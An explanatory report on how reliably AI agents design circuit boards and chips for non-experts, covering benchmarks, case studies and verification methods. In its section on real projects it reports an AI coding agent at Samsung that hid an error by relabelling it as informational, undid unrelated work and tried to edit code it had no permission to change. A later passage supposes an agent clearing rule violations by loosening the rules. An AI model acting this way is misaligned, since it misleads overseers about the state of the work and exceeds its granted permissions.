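EEBench also tests circuits without their layout. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) describes 13 analog and digital design tasks in which simulation measures how well the circuit performs. Technical performance makes up 65% of the score and cost, compared with a reference parts list, makes up the other 35%, so the percentages are not success rates. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus ten points. In a November 2026 snapshot of the results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 83.9%.

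If the two parts of the score simply add up, Gemini 4 Carbon could have reached 83.9% with full marks for technical performance and 54% for cost, or with full marks for cost and only 75% for technical performance. In the first case, every circuit would do its job but with rather expensive parts, which the gardener would hardly notice on an order of five boards. The technical shortfall in the second case could ruin the order.

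Even the technical part alone would not show how likely a circuit is to work. A technical average of 75% could mean that three circuits in four are perfect and the fourth is useless, or that every circuit scores 75%. The ranking of the models is also uncertain because there are only 13 tasks. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is 6.6 points, less than the ten-point margin of error on Astra's score.

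EEBench's developer, atopile, sells a system that lets AI agents design boards as code, so it has an interest in showing that models design boards well. It discloses that interest and acknowledges that the benchmark does not yet cover layout, manufacture or bring-up. Quilter, which points out both the interest and the omissions, sells competing layout software.

### Layout

A circuit board layout can have faults despite a high score. According to Quilter, the first commercial autorouters, programs that draw a board's copper tracks, appeared in the 1970s. Their usual measure was the completion rate, the share of connections the program made without breaking a design rule. Engineers learned to distrust it. On a board with 400 connections, 99% completion leaves four missing. Even at 100%, the board can pass the design rule check (DRC), an automatic test of its geometry, and still have tracks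 that interfere with each other or have the wrong impedance.

Posch raised a similar doubt about OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-6 Astra, asking whether it would work only under strictly controlled conditions, as most autorouters do. The evidence at the launch in September 2026 was one video of a run that took just under three minutes. OpenAI called the board manufacturable, which, as Quilter points out, means that a factory could make it, but a board can be manufacturable and still not work.

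The best numerical evidence on recent models comes from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69% on PCB Gym, the company's internal test of placing components and routing the connections between them, up from 25% for Fable 5. Because the test is internal, an outsider can't tell whether 69% means that about three layouts in ten were bad or that the average layout earned 69% of the marks.

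Fable 5.2 also designed the three working prototypes that Anthropic presented. EconoTimes reports that the hardware company Diode Computers assembled them under the model's direction, and that the model moved signals on the speakerphone to other chip pins to relieve crowded routing. Because the prototypes are complete devices, they are better evidence for the gardener's purposes than any layout score. They do not show how long the devices will last or whether they would pass commercial certification.

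An AI agent can call a rule-based router as a tool instead of routing the board itself. *PCBWorld* (Song, Park and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a KiCad-based environment for testing routing agents and noted that learning-based methods still lagged behind rule-based routers. Quilter reports that engineers on the KiCad forum considered placement harder than routing, because good placement requires understanding the circuit. For instance, a correctly connected sensor can still give the gardener the wrong temperature if it sits next to a warm voltage regulator.

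### Chips

*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) reports a test with 24 digital and 9 analog tasks that covers chip design from written specification to finished layout, rather than RTL code alone. Independent programs run functional tests and physical checks on each result. They also analyse the timing and power of digital chips after layout, and repeat the simulation of analog chips with the unwanted resistance and capacitance that the layout adds.

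Six agents made 396 runs, and 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the final analog designs qualified. These percentages are consistent with each agent attempting every task twice, which would mean 72 successes in 288 digital runs and 38 in 108 analog runs. A benchmark that tested only RTL code would probably report higher success rates, because some designs fail at later stages. For example, a chip whose code works correctly in simulation may be too slow once software has placed and wired its circuits.

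Some agents had trouble keeping a design valid while improving it, so a user who asks for a smaller or cheaper version of a working design may get a broken one back. The agents also struggled to repair faults that had already been diagnosed. An engineer's list of faults is therefore of limited use to a user who must rely on the AI to fix them.

### Questions about boards, and the shapes of parts

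*PCB-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about printed circuit boards. The benchmark has about 3,700 written questions, roughly half of them multiple-choice versions of the others, and about 500 more with pictures. One multiple-choice question is why high-frequency tracks should not run close to analog circuits. The correct option of the five is that the two can couple electromagnetically and spoil the analog signal. The score on open questions depends on how closely the model's answer resembles a reference answer.

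The researchers also collected 174 complete designs, but they asked the models to interpret them rather than make new ones. They found that the models of the time had substantial gaps in reasoning about placement and following design constraints. Low scores on such questions are a warning sign, but high scores would be less informative, because an agent can explain why a noisy track should stay away from a sensor and then draw one right beside it.

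The gardener's sensor also needs a case, and BenchCAD tests whether a model can write the program that generates a three-dimensional mechanical part. Its first version has 17,900 parts in 106 families. Version 2.0 has 150 families and was designed to let models use tools and refine their work over several rounds. EconoTimes reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on version 2.1, nearly double Fable 5.1's score.

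The first version scores a part by dividing space into small cubes. It counts the cubes that both the model's part and the correct one fill, and divides by the number that at least one of them fills. A part that does not fit can still score highly. For example, if the correct part is a mounting plate 100 mm square and 10 mm thick, with four screw holes 5 mm across, a model that left out all four holes would still score about 99%, because the holes make up less than 1% of the plate. The gardener would discover the missing holes when trying to screw the plate on, but most faults in the circuit would be harder to find.

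### Which results are closest to the delegator's question

The scores of 77.5% on schematics and 4.6% on complete boards come from different tasks, and better models do not explain the gap. Gemini-3-Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, scored the 77.5%, while Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.1% on *EDA Bench*. A complete board needs a correct schematic and a correct layout, and one serious fault in either could cap its score. The schematic study also gave its model prepared chip descriptions and told it where its errors were, whereas the *EDA Bench* agents had to find the information and the errors themselves.

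The small number of tasks adds to the uncertainty. With 13, 35 or 65 tasks, a few easy or difficult circuits can move a score by several points. Li and colleagues say that benchmarks for boards are hard to build because design work costs between 20 and 50 cents a pin and companies rarely publish their designs. They note that academic studies typically use fewer than 20 boards.

Of these tests, *EDA Bench* has the task closest to the gardener's, because the agent has to deliver a whole board and the grade depends on what the board does. The schematic study reports a more useful figure, the share of single attempts that pass, for each type of circuit. Its 51.7% for larger systems is a reasonable upper limit for Gemini-3-Flash on complete boards of that kind, since a complete board needs a sound layout as well as a correct schematic.

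The plausible range of failure rates for the newest models is wide. Three complete devices that worked without circuit fixes would be very surprising from an agent as weak as those in the May tests, even if Anthropic picked its best results. But three successes are too few to rule out a high error rate. Anyone delegating a design who needs a figure today would do better to assume a substantial chance of failure on any board with several interacting parts than to use 84% or 90% from a benchmark.

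Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't rule out validation failures, because someone who understands hardware wrote each task. A benchmark with a fixed prompt can't measure how often a novice's omissions or wrong answers to the agent's questions ruin a design.

To measure the failure rate directly, testers could give an AI requests in novices' own words and order the boards exactly as the AI designed them. An engineer would check each board for faults, including those the novice wouldn't notice. A hundred designs would be enough to measure the failure rate to within about ten percentage points. At about $200 an order, the price of Svensson's synthesizer, they would cost about $20,000 plus the engineer's time.

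## What went wrong in real projects, and who noticed?

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence on who finds the faults comes from people's and companies' accounts of their own projects. The cases below start with faults someone noticed on a screen, then turn to one nobody noticed until the finished board failed.

### Faults found on the screen

Samsung's System LSI division designs processors and other chips. According to TechRadar's *Samsung thinks Claude Code can help it boost chip design*, it gave its software developers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in May 2026 and later extended its use to chip design and verification. One job was to check the internal data connections of a custom system-on-chip, a single chip that combines a processor, a memory controller and other functions. The documentation was nonstandard, and the RTL code for the memory controller was late.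 Claude Code built a simulated test environment with placeholder blocks for the missing code and wrote test scenarios, so the engineers could start looking for errors before the design was complete. Jeong (2026), in *Samsung accelerates SoC design in South Korea with Claude, narrowing Qualcomm gap*, reports that the job took two days instead of more than a month.

TechSpot describes three faults in Claude Code's work at the division. It responded to an error by relabelling it as an informational message, without fixing the cause. When asked to reverse one feature, it undid unrelated finished work. It also tried to change RTL code it had no permission to touch. The reports don't connect any of these faults to the two-day job.

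The relabelled error would be the most dangerous of the three for someone who can't check the work, because the change removed the warning and any reason to look further. A user who judged progress by the number of errors would have seen one fewer and concluded that the design had improved. Samsung's engineers inspect the agent's output by hand before anyone uses it. TechRadar adds that the company also has Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT but doesn't use them for this checking.

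The reports mention no damage to a chip, so the known loss is the time spent reviewing the output and restoring the lost work. That is a small loss for Samsung. Even if the review added a week to the two-day job, the work would still take less than a third of the original month.

A second-year engineer at the division was in a position more like the gardener's, having never used Claude Code and not knowing the USB communication standards. The engineer used the agent to build models of USB devices for an emulator, a system that imitates hardware, and to adapt an Android driver. The work took one day instead of about a month. Someone new to USB would have trouble telling whether such a model follows the standard, and an error could matter later because a test that relies on a faulty model may pass a faulty design. Unlike the gardener, however, the engineer worked among specialists who could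 check the result.

A design that looks finished can fool an experienced designer too, at least for a while. *AI-assisted PCB design for energy monitoring* (whatnick, 2026) describes using AI and KiCad scripts to design a board around the ADE9000, a chip that measures electricity use. The first AI version dates from 7 May, and the routing was complete the next day. Over the following nine days, the designer rerouted the board several times, changed its connectors and moved the decoupling capacitors, which steady a chip's supply voltage, closer to the chip. The electrical and design rule checks ran throughout.

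On 17 May the designer corrected the 3D model of a socket for a current sensor, which faced the wrong way. The socket's body did not line up with its pads, but extra shapes drawn over the copper pads had made it look plausible in the 3D view. Frazelle had spotted backward sockets in a rendered picture, but here the picture helped hide the problem. The correction required only another revision.

According to whatnick, false confidence is the main danger of AI-assisted layout. Older autorouters produced ugly tracks that made engineers suspicious, whereas AI can produce a neat board that performs badly when measured, and people take longer to doubt it because it looks neat. A gardener with no other reason for doubt might start to question the design only after the boards arrive.

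A beginner can also be too suspicious. In *You still need to know things*, stuxf describes wanting a circuit board for an electronic wearable after working on only one board before. The beginner tried several AI programs, but none produced a design that felt safe to send to a factory. The post identifies no specific faults, so the designs may have been bad, or the beginner may have been unable to recognise a good one. Someone who rejects every design catches all the bad ones but also rejects all the good ones. The beginner lost only time, but still had no board.

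The beginner suspected that inexperience was partly to blame for the poor designs themselves. In computer-security competitions, where the same person was moderately skilled, prompting an AI was sometimes enough to solve a problem that fewer than ten of roughly a thousand teams had solved, even though the other teams could use AI too. This suggests that knowing a field helps people get good work out of an AI as well as check it. This is one person's impression from an undated post, and the tools have probably improved since. The beginner responded by going back and learning the basics of board design.

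### Faults found on the way to production

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* presented a device that GPT-6 Astra had designed to let its user talk to the Codex agent. The fullest account of the project is in Chinese, in 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026). Two members of OpenAI's hardware team wanted to know whether the model could create a complete device without direct human edits.

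Astra worked out what the device had to do and how it should look, drawing on toys, games and an earlier OpenAI product. It designed the enclosure and the internal structure that holds the parts, chose the electronic components, laid out a circuit board to fit inside, and wrote the software. The two employees finished the design in less than a week as a side project, and a contract manufacturer made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

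The prototypes were not ready for mass production. According to 凤凰网, Astra did not consistently allow for the limits of the manufacturer's equipment, the details that assembly requires, or the tolerances. A tolerance is the amount by which a real part may differ from its drawing. For example, if a plug is 9.0 mm wide, its opening is 9.2 mm, and each dimension can be off by 0.2 mm, a single prototype may fit, but some plugs in mass production won't, even though every part is within its limits.

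The design needed several rounds of review and revision to reach production standard. OpenAI has not said what they cost, or which faults its staff found and which the manufacturer found. The two employees could at least discuss an objection with the manufacturer and judge whether a revision resolved it, but the gardener would have to pass each objection back to the AI and trust the new version.

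The case is good evidence that a recent model can take a modest device as far as a prototype, and it is more informative than most demonstrations because OpenAI disclosed the shortcomings. A prototype may be enough for a gardener who needs one greenhouse sensor, and most of the production problems would not arise unless the gardener decided to sell a thousand.

### A fault found at first power-on

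The GigaShield is an adapter that connects an Arduino Giga, a modern hobbyist computer board that works at 3.3 volts, to a Z80, a 1970s processor that works at 5 volts. Its owner paid a freelancer $468 for the first version. That board had trouble with the Z80 because its level shifters, the chips that translate signals between the two voltages, were a type that detects the direction of each signal automatically. A human designer chose this unsuitable part before any AI took over the design.

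The owner then redesigned the board with Claude Code. The new version used ten level shifters with a direction control pin and carried 72 signals. There was no schematic, and nobody drew a layout by hand. A Python script generated the board file, Quilter's software routed the tracks, and a factory made the boards.

The fault was in two connectors, each with two columns of 18 pins. Pin numbers on such connectors conventionally alternate between the columns. The script followed this convention when it assigned signals to pin numbers, but when it positioned the pins, it numbered all of one column before starting the other.

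| Row of the connector | Conventional pin numbers | Pin numbers on the GigaShield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 19 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 20 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 3 and 21 |
| 17 | 33 and 34 | 17 and 35 |
| 18 | 35 and 36 | 18 and 36 |

Nearly every signal on these connectors was therefore in the wrong place. In row 17, the Z80 needed its clock, the regular pulse that drives the processor, on pin 33 and a control signal on pin 34. The pad in the clock's position belonged to another signal, and the pad for the control signal was pin 35, which the script had connected to ground.

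The board had passed every check before manufacture. Its tracks met the width and spacing rules and joined the pads specified in the script. A rendered picture showed the connectors as grids of identical holes. The factory's review did find a capacitor too close to one of the chips, and the owner agreed to leave it off. But the manufacturing files don't record which hole should carry which Z80 signal, so the factory could not have noticed the numbering mistake from them.

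The owner noticed when the board didn't work. In an early test, four of five control signals had the right value, and the owner blamed the fifth on a minor problem elsewhere. Then the Z80 failed to respond to 16 clock cycles in a row. The owner checked both power supplies, the direction settings, the soldering and the fit of the connectors. The owner also noticed that all the suspect signals passed through the same two connectors, and traced the problem to the script.

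The correction swapped two lines of code, but it could not fix the boards already made, because no software can send a signal through a pad joined to ground, and each level shifter moves all eight of its signals in the same direction. The board had to be revised and manufactured again. The owner paid nothing for manufacture because the factory sponsored the project, but put the normal price at about $50 a run. The greater loss was the owner's time, since preparing new manufacturing files took around fourteen hours instead of the expected twenty minutes or so.

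About six of those hours went on a false alarm. The factory's automatic check rejected the new files because some tracks appeared to be too close to pads. The owner's design rule check then reported the same 121 spacing violations after every routing run, whatever the settings. Claude Code read the logs and suggested several explanations, all wrong. Eventually the owner ran the check on the board without tracks, got no violations, and looked more closely at where the 121 were. They were places where a track met the pad it was supposed to connect to. The factory accepted the files after the owner increased the spacing. A novice who trusted the check could have kept asking the AI to repair a fault that didn't exist.

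Another fault would have gone into the new boards if the owner had not asked Claude Code to compare the script with the level shifter's datasheet. In about fifteen minutes, the agent found that a resistor set one of the chips to the wrong direction at power-up, so the Z80 side would have driven the lines meant to carry the clock and reset signals to it. The owner thought this could eventually have destroyed several $70 Arduino boards. Claude Code had made the mistake three weeks earlier. Tests on the failed board had not revealed it because the owner had set that chip's direction with a jumper wire.

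Claude Code's review was useful, but it depended on the owner's knowledge. The owner knew to ask for a comparison with the datasheet, specified what to look at, and recognised the one serious finding among mostly trivial ones. Someone without that knowledge, such as a gardener, might have asked only whether the board was correct.

### A computer that worked first time

Quilter's software also laid out a much more complicated design that did work. According to VentureBeat, the company used it to design a small Linux computer with a processor board and a larger board with the connectors. Together the boards had 843 components and 5,141 pins, with tracks on eight layers. The AI had to place the components and route the connections. It learned by making layouts and receiving feedback on whether they met electrical, thermal and manufacturing requirements, and does not use a language model.

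The software completed about 98% of the routing and broke no design rules. Engineers then reviewed the layout, fixed the remaining problems and prepared the manufacturing files. Both boards passed their power-on tests and started Linux on the first attempt. The project took one week instead of the usual eleven, and 38.5 hours of human work instead of the 428 that professional designers had quoted.

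These are the company's own figures, from a project it chose to publicise, but a working computer is hard to dismiss. Quilter estimates that only about 10% of boards work in the first version, whoever designs them. If that rate applied to this computer, it probably didn't work by luck alone.

The AI and the engineers share the credit for this success. On boards of this size, the missing 2% of the routing was probably dozens of connections, so the AI's layout would not have worked without the human cleanup. The engineers also started from a reference platform by the chip manufacturer NXP, so much of the circuit already had a sound basis. The GigaShield shows how much the starting point matters. Quilter's software connected the pads it was given in that project too, but the script had put them in the wrong places.

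Cutting the work by about 90% saves a company a lot, but the remaining 38.5 hours are the difficult part for a delegator who can't check the design. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost $3,850, about nineteen times what Svensson spent on an entire synthesizer. The gardener's board is far simpler and would need much less cleanup, but even two hours at that rate would double the cost of a $200 order.

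### Who noticed the faults

In most of these projects, the person who found the fault could do something that the gardener cannot.

| Fault | Who or what revealed it | What the gardener would probably have seen |
|---|---|---|
| An error relabelled as information (Samsung) | Engineers with access to the agent's changes | A shorter list of errors |
| A socket model that faced the wrong way (energy monitor) | An experienced designer | A convincing picture |
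| Neglected factory limits and tolerances (OpenAI) | Reviews before production | A working prototype |
| Wrong pin positions (GigaShield) | First power-on, then the owner's measurements | A dead board |
| Wrong direction at power-up (GigaShield redesign) | Claude Code, when the owner asked for a datasheet comparison | A neat design, then perhaps a damaged Arduino |
| Unfinished routing (Quilter's computer) | Engineers during cleanup | Missing connections, if the design program listed them |

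Experts found faults early enough to correct them cheaply. The factory found a crowded capacitor but missed the incorrect pin positions, which made the board useless. Turning a board on for the first time required the least knowledge, since anyone can see that a device does nothing, but this test came after the boards had been made and gave only a hint of the cause. The same test would not have revealed the OpenAI device's tolerance problems, because the prototypes were good enough to use.

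Finding errors early also depended on someone deciding to check. The GigaShield's owner knew enough to find the numbering mistake before ordering, and later estimated that testing the connectors with loose wires would have exposed it within an hour. But the owner could not find the level shifters in a form that suited such a test, and ordered the boards without one, which was a reasonable risk at hobby prices.

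These cases don't give a failure rate, and more cases wouldn't either, because people choose which projects to write about. Companies have reasons to publish successes, while a hobbyist may find a mysterious failure makes a better story. Suppose a thousand people order AI-designed boards and a hundred of them get faulty ones, a failure rate of 10%. If 5% of the people with faulty boards publish an account and only 1% of the others do, five of the fourteen accounts, or 36%, will describe failures. If the percentages are reversed, only one of forty-six will, or about 2%.

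The accounts also can't include faults that nobody noticed. In every failure described here, someone recognised that something was wrong and, in most cases, could explain it.

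## What do automatic checks and proofs establish, and what do they miss?

Automatic checks can find faults that a delegator would never notice, and they take little training to run. But the GigaShield passed every check before manufacture and still didn't work. Each check compares a design with a reference, such as a list of rules, a set of expected outputs or a mathematical statement, and reports any mismatches. If the reference is wrong or incomplete, a faulty design can pass.

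| Check | What it relies on | What a pass shows | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC | Pin types in the schematic symbols | No connection breaks a general electrical rule | Resistors that set the wrong supply voltage |
| DRC | The schematic and a list of limits | The board's geometry is within those limits | A microphone that faces the wall of its case |
| Circuit simulation | Models of the parts, chosen inputs | The modelled circuit works for those inputs | A burst of current that nobody included |
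| RTL simulation | A testbench | The code gave the expected outputs in those tests | An error at a value nobody tried |
| Equivalence checking | An earlier version of the design | The new version behaves like the old one | A fault that both versions share |
| Formal verification | A model, a property and assumptions | The property holds for every input the assumptions allow | A requirement that nobody stated |
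| Prototype measurement | The units and conditions of the test | Those units worked under those conditions | Corrosion after a damp winter |

### Connected and correctly connected

Every pin in a schematic symbol has a declared type, such as input, output or power supply, and an electrical rules check (ERC) looks for combinations of types that make no electrical sense. Electronic Specifier's *AI schematic generation shifts the engineering bottleneck to verification* lists unconnected pins, power inputs with no supply, and conflicting outputs among the errors ERC finds. The check doesn't use datasheets, so it cannot confirm that a connected pin is connected correctly.

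Dumont and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pin called nRESET. The "n" usually means that a low voltage triggers the reset, so the chip stays in reset while the pin is at ground. If an AI wires this pin straight to ground, an electrical rules check (ERC) will normally accept the connection, but the chip will never start.

Their other example is a voltage regulator, a chip that supplies a steady voltage to the rest of the board. Two feedback resistors set that voltage. The regulator adjusts its output until the voltage at the point between the resistors equals a fixed internal reference. If R1 runs from the output to that point and R2 runs from there to ground, then

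V_out = V_ref × (1 + R1/R2)

A voltage regulator with a 0.6-volt reference outputs 3.3 volts when its feedback resistors are 450 and 100 kilohms. Suppose the AI chose those resistors but put a similar regulator with a 0.8-volt reference in the parts list. The output would be 4.4 volts, above the 3.6-volt limit of many radio chips. An electrical rules check (ERC) would report no error with either regulator, because the same pins connect to the same two resistors.

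ERC also relies on the schematic symbols being correct. If the AI drew a chip's symbol with two pins swapped, the schematic can be consistent with the symbol but wrong for the real chip. Dumont and colleagues count this among the errors that existing design tools cannot detect. According to Electronic Specifier, KiCad's documentation states that ERC can't guarantee a working design.

Design rule checking (DRC) compares the board's layout with numerical limits on track widths, drill sizes and the gaps between pieces of copper. It can show that a factory should be able to make the board, but many parts have physical requirements that those limits don't cover. Electronic Specifier mentions a microphone, which needs an opening in the case in front of it, and a small antenna, whose range depends on its position at the board's edge, the clearance around it and the material of the case. An engineer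 can add a rule that keeps copper away from the antenna, but must first realise that the antenna needs one.

A DRC violation is not always a fault, either. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) notes that chip designs face thousands of such rules, many of them negotiable. A clean report can therefore mean that the design follows the original rules or that someone relaxed them. An agent that can edit the rules could clear a violation by lowering the limit, much as Claude Code relabelled an error at Samsung, and the gardener would still get a clean report.

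### Is seventy minutes enough?

Electronic Specifier's main example is a small battery-powered audio recorder. It must record speech continuously, store it, synchronise with a phone over Bluetooth and support "real-time transcription". The draft schematic sensibly connects a microphone, a controller and a 1-gigabit memory chip.

A gigabit is 2^30 bits, or 134,217,728 bytes. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second, with two bytes per sample, takes up 32,000 bytes a second. The memory is therefore full after 134,217,728 / 32,000 = 4,194 seconds, or about 70 minutes. The real figure is somewhat lower because the file system needs space and memory of this type has some bad blocks.

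No rule check can determine whether 70 minutes of recording time is enough, because that depends on what the owner wants to record. It is plenty for voice notes but too short for many lectures. Recording an eight-hour working day would take about 922 million bytes, nearly seven times what the chip holds. Compressing the audio to a quarter of its size would extend the recording time to about 4 hours 40 minutes, but the extra processing would shorten the battery life.

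The transcription requirement is even less clear. The recorder could transcribe speech itself or send the audio to a phone or a cloud service, and each choice needs a different amount of memory, radio capacity and power. An engineer drawing the schematic by hand might have asked which one the customer meant. Electronic Specifier warns that an AI can take the ambiguous requirement and produce a finished-looking drawing based on assumptions that nobody has agreed to.

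Most hardware questions are hard for a layperson, but anyone who wants a recorder can say whether 70 minutes of recording time is enough. However, the design files list the memory chip's part number rather than the recording time, so the owner probably won't know there is anything to decide.

### Simulation and coverage

A circuit simulator calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit over time. It can detect the wrong feedback resistors if its model of the regulator has the right reference voltage. The engineer has to supply models of the parts and choose the inputs, which Dumont and colleagues describe as slow and hard to scale to large boards.

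A simulation with the wrong inputs can make a faulty design look sound. Suppose the gardener's sensor draws 0.025 milliamps on average, but 15 milliamps for a few thousandths of a second whenever the radio transmits. An ageing coin cell might have an internal resistance of 40 ohms, so the average current would lower its voltage by only 0.001 volts, while the burst would lower it by 0.6 volts. If the cell supplies 2.9 volts before the burst and the sensor chip needs 2.5, the board will fail each time it tries to send a reading. A simulation that used only the average current would show no problem.

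Simulation can reveal a failure the engineer didn't anticipate, so Dumont and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that ERC, DRC and simulation all catch only anticipated problems. The engineer who simulated the AI-designed latch for Predictable Designs didn't have to predict how it would fail, because the simulation showed how. But someone still had to suspect the latch enough to simulate it, and apply the signals that made it fail.

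Chip designers use coverage measures to see how much of an RTL design a testbench has exercised. Line coverage, for example, is the share of lines that ran at least once. Suppose a chip has to raise an alarm when a battery is at 20% or below, but the AI writes the condition as "level < 20". A testbench tries levels of 50 and 10 and gets the right result both times. Every line has run and the condition has been both true and false, so line and branch coverage are 100%, even though the alarm doesn't sound at exactly 20%.

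Code coverage can't reveal a feature that the AI forgot to write. If the specification requires a second alarm for overheating and the code has none, tests can still cover 100% of the existing code. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single coverage measure can establish that verification is complete. Engineers therefore also list the situations that the tests should reach, but both that list and the expected outputs depend on their writer's understanding of the specification. An AI that misread the specification when writing the code may repeat its mistake in the testbench.

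A simulator could test the battery alarm at all 101 whole percentages, but even a simple processor has far too many possible states for that. A mathematical proof can cover them all without trying each one.

### Does the new version match the old one?

Equivalence checking compares an existing design with a changed version, and either proves that they behave the same for all inputs or finds a case where they differ. This suits tasks where an AI makes a working circuit smaller or faster, because the original design serves as the specification.

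OpenAI published an account of this kind of work on November 18, 2026. Its models improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's own chip for running AI models, and in hardware from the chipmaker AMD. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 describes the results in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*. One redesigned multiplier for Jalapeño took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two, and OpenAI has confirmed the related improvements on physical chips. On a flagship AMD graphics processor that engineers had refined for years, the models improved power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

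In the AMD project, the model rewrote the RTL, and Synopsys design tools then checked whether each block still behaved as before and measured its power, performance and area. OpenAI has not said which equivalence checks it used. 雷峰网 explains that this matters because the check needed depends on what the model did to the registers, which store intermediate results from one clock cycle to the next. If the registers are unchanged, a tool can compare the logic between them piece by piece. If the model has moved or removed registers, the two versions no longer have matching internal values, so the tool has to compare their behaviour over time. This is called sequential equivalence checking, and it covers every permitted sequence of inputs, starting from the reset state.

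雷峰网 gives the example of a circuit that has to hold its data while the circuit receiving it is busy. If an AI removes a register to save space, the circuit may still work when data flows steadily, but lose or repeat an item when the receiver pauses just as a new one arrives. Testing a few sums wouldn't reveal this fault. A sequential check could, but such checks sometimes run out of time or memory on large designs, and then the engineer still doesn't know whether the circuit is faulty.

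Even when a new design is compared with a trusted original, someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. The faster multiplier, for example, gives its answer a cycle earlier than the old one. That is an improvement if the surrounding circuits can use the early answer, but a fault if they still read it a cycle later, when the output may have changed.

AMD's acceptance of the changes is good evidence that they were sound, because an error in a manufactured graphics processor would be very expensive. AMD also had a well-tested original to compare them with, which the gardener lacks. If an AI designs a faulty sensor and then a cheaper version, an equivalence check can show only that the two behave the same, so a cheaper version with the same fault would pass.

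OpenAI also tested its models without an original to match. It gave them either the RTL of two small open processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, to improve, or only a written specification and an interface template. It scored 9,881 runs, giving a design zero if it failed the functional tests or was more than 16 times the size of the original. The models generally did better when they started from the specification. But 雷峰网 points out that the specification could leave out features of the original processors, such as performance counters and some additional instructions. A design without them could score well and still be useless to a customer who needed them.

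### What a formal proof needs

Formal verification needs a model of the design, a precisely stated property and a set of assumptions about the inputs. For a chip, the model can be the RTL code. Suppose several parts of a chip share one memory, and each has to request access and wait for permission. An engineer might want to prove that nobody waits too long. In SystemVerilog, a common language for such properties, this could be written as:

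`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) request |-> ##[1:4] grant);`

This property requires that whenever a request is active at a clock tick, permission follows within the next four ticks, unless the chip resets. The engineer might add the assumption that a part keeps its request active until it gets permission. A program called a model checker then either proves the property for all permitted inputs or produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks it.

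A circuit that always gives every part of the chip permission satisfies this property, but two parts could then write to the memory at once and corrupt each other's data. The engineer needs a second property, that no two parts ever have permission at the same time, and probably a third about the data. The assumptions can also be wrong. For example, if they accidentally rule out all requests, the property holds because the situation it describes never occurs.

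Zheng and colleagues say such a property must be valid code, express the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals at the right clock cycles. A tool can confirm the first automatically, but passing that check is weak evidence that the property meets the other two requirements. *Formal Verification First*, a sponsored post for the verification company Axiomise in Semiconductor Engineering, makes a strong case for the certainty of proofs, but limits that certainty to behaviour "within defined constraints" and acknowledges that specifications are often incomplete or ambiguous.

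When the properties are good, a model checker can make an unreliable AI much more useful. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs*, Das, Jha and colleagues introduced bugs into the RTL of a small processor and had language models repair them. They accepted only repairs that passed a model checker, so a wrong guess did little harm if it broke a stated property. The method fixed up to 98% of single-line bugs and 93% of multi-line bugs. But it starts from a failed property, so it can only repair bugs that break a property someone has already written down.

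### Cheaper proofs, mostly in software

Until recently, proofs about whole programs required too much work for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had historically taken years of expert effort.

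In fuzz testing, a small program feeds a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see if it crashes. This shows only that the library didn't crash on the inputs tried, so Claude's task was to prove that it can't crash on any input up to a given size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these small programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that each program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

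The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines. No person could read all of these proofs, but no one needs to because a small, trusted program checks every step. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

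This is strong evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce, but the property proved is modest. An image library that turned every picture upside down could pass, as long as it never crashed. The guarantee also covers only the library uses that the 239 programs exercise. It holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a program with a flawless proof can still go wrong if the physical processor has a fault, as the 1994 Pentium did.

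OpenNET reports that Claude also proved a stronger property, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib data-compression format follows the published standard. That was possible because the standard already existed, and no such standard exists for the gardener's sensor.

Other projects have tried to reduce the assumptions behind a proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the instruction set of most personal computers. The proof is about the finished machine code, so it doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler (the software that translates source code into machine code).

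Evidence that a formal model matches the real system often comes from ordinary testing. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy parts of the standard Python interpreter into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. One of the functions they show calculates how many numbers are in a range with a given step. Every proof about it makes the sensible assumption that the step is not zero, so the proofs don't cover what happens if other code passes a zero.

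All of these projects concern software. Formal tools for RTL work in a similar way, so proofs that are easier to produce may well help chip designers. They will help less with the gardener's board. A proof could rule out a crash in the sensor's software but not a flat battery, and many of the board's likely faults involve voltages, radio waves, heat or the shape of the case.

### Measurement on a prototype

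Engineers use both proofs and prototype measurements. A proof covers every permitted input to a model of the design, while measuring a prototype covers far fewer inputs but doesn't require a model.

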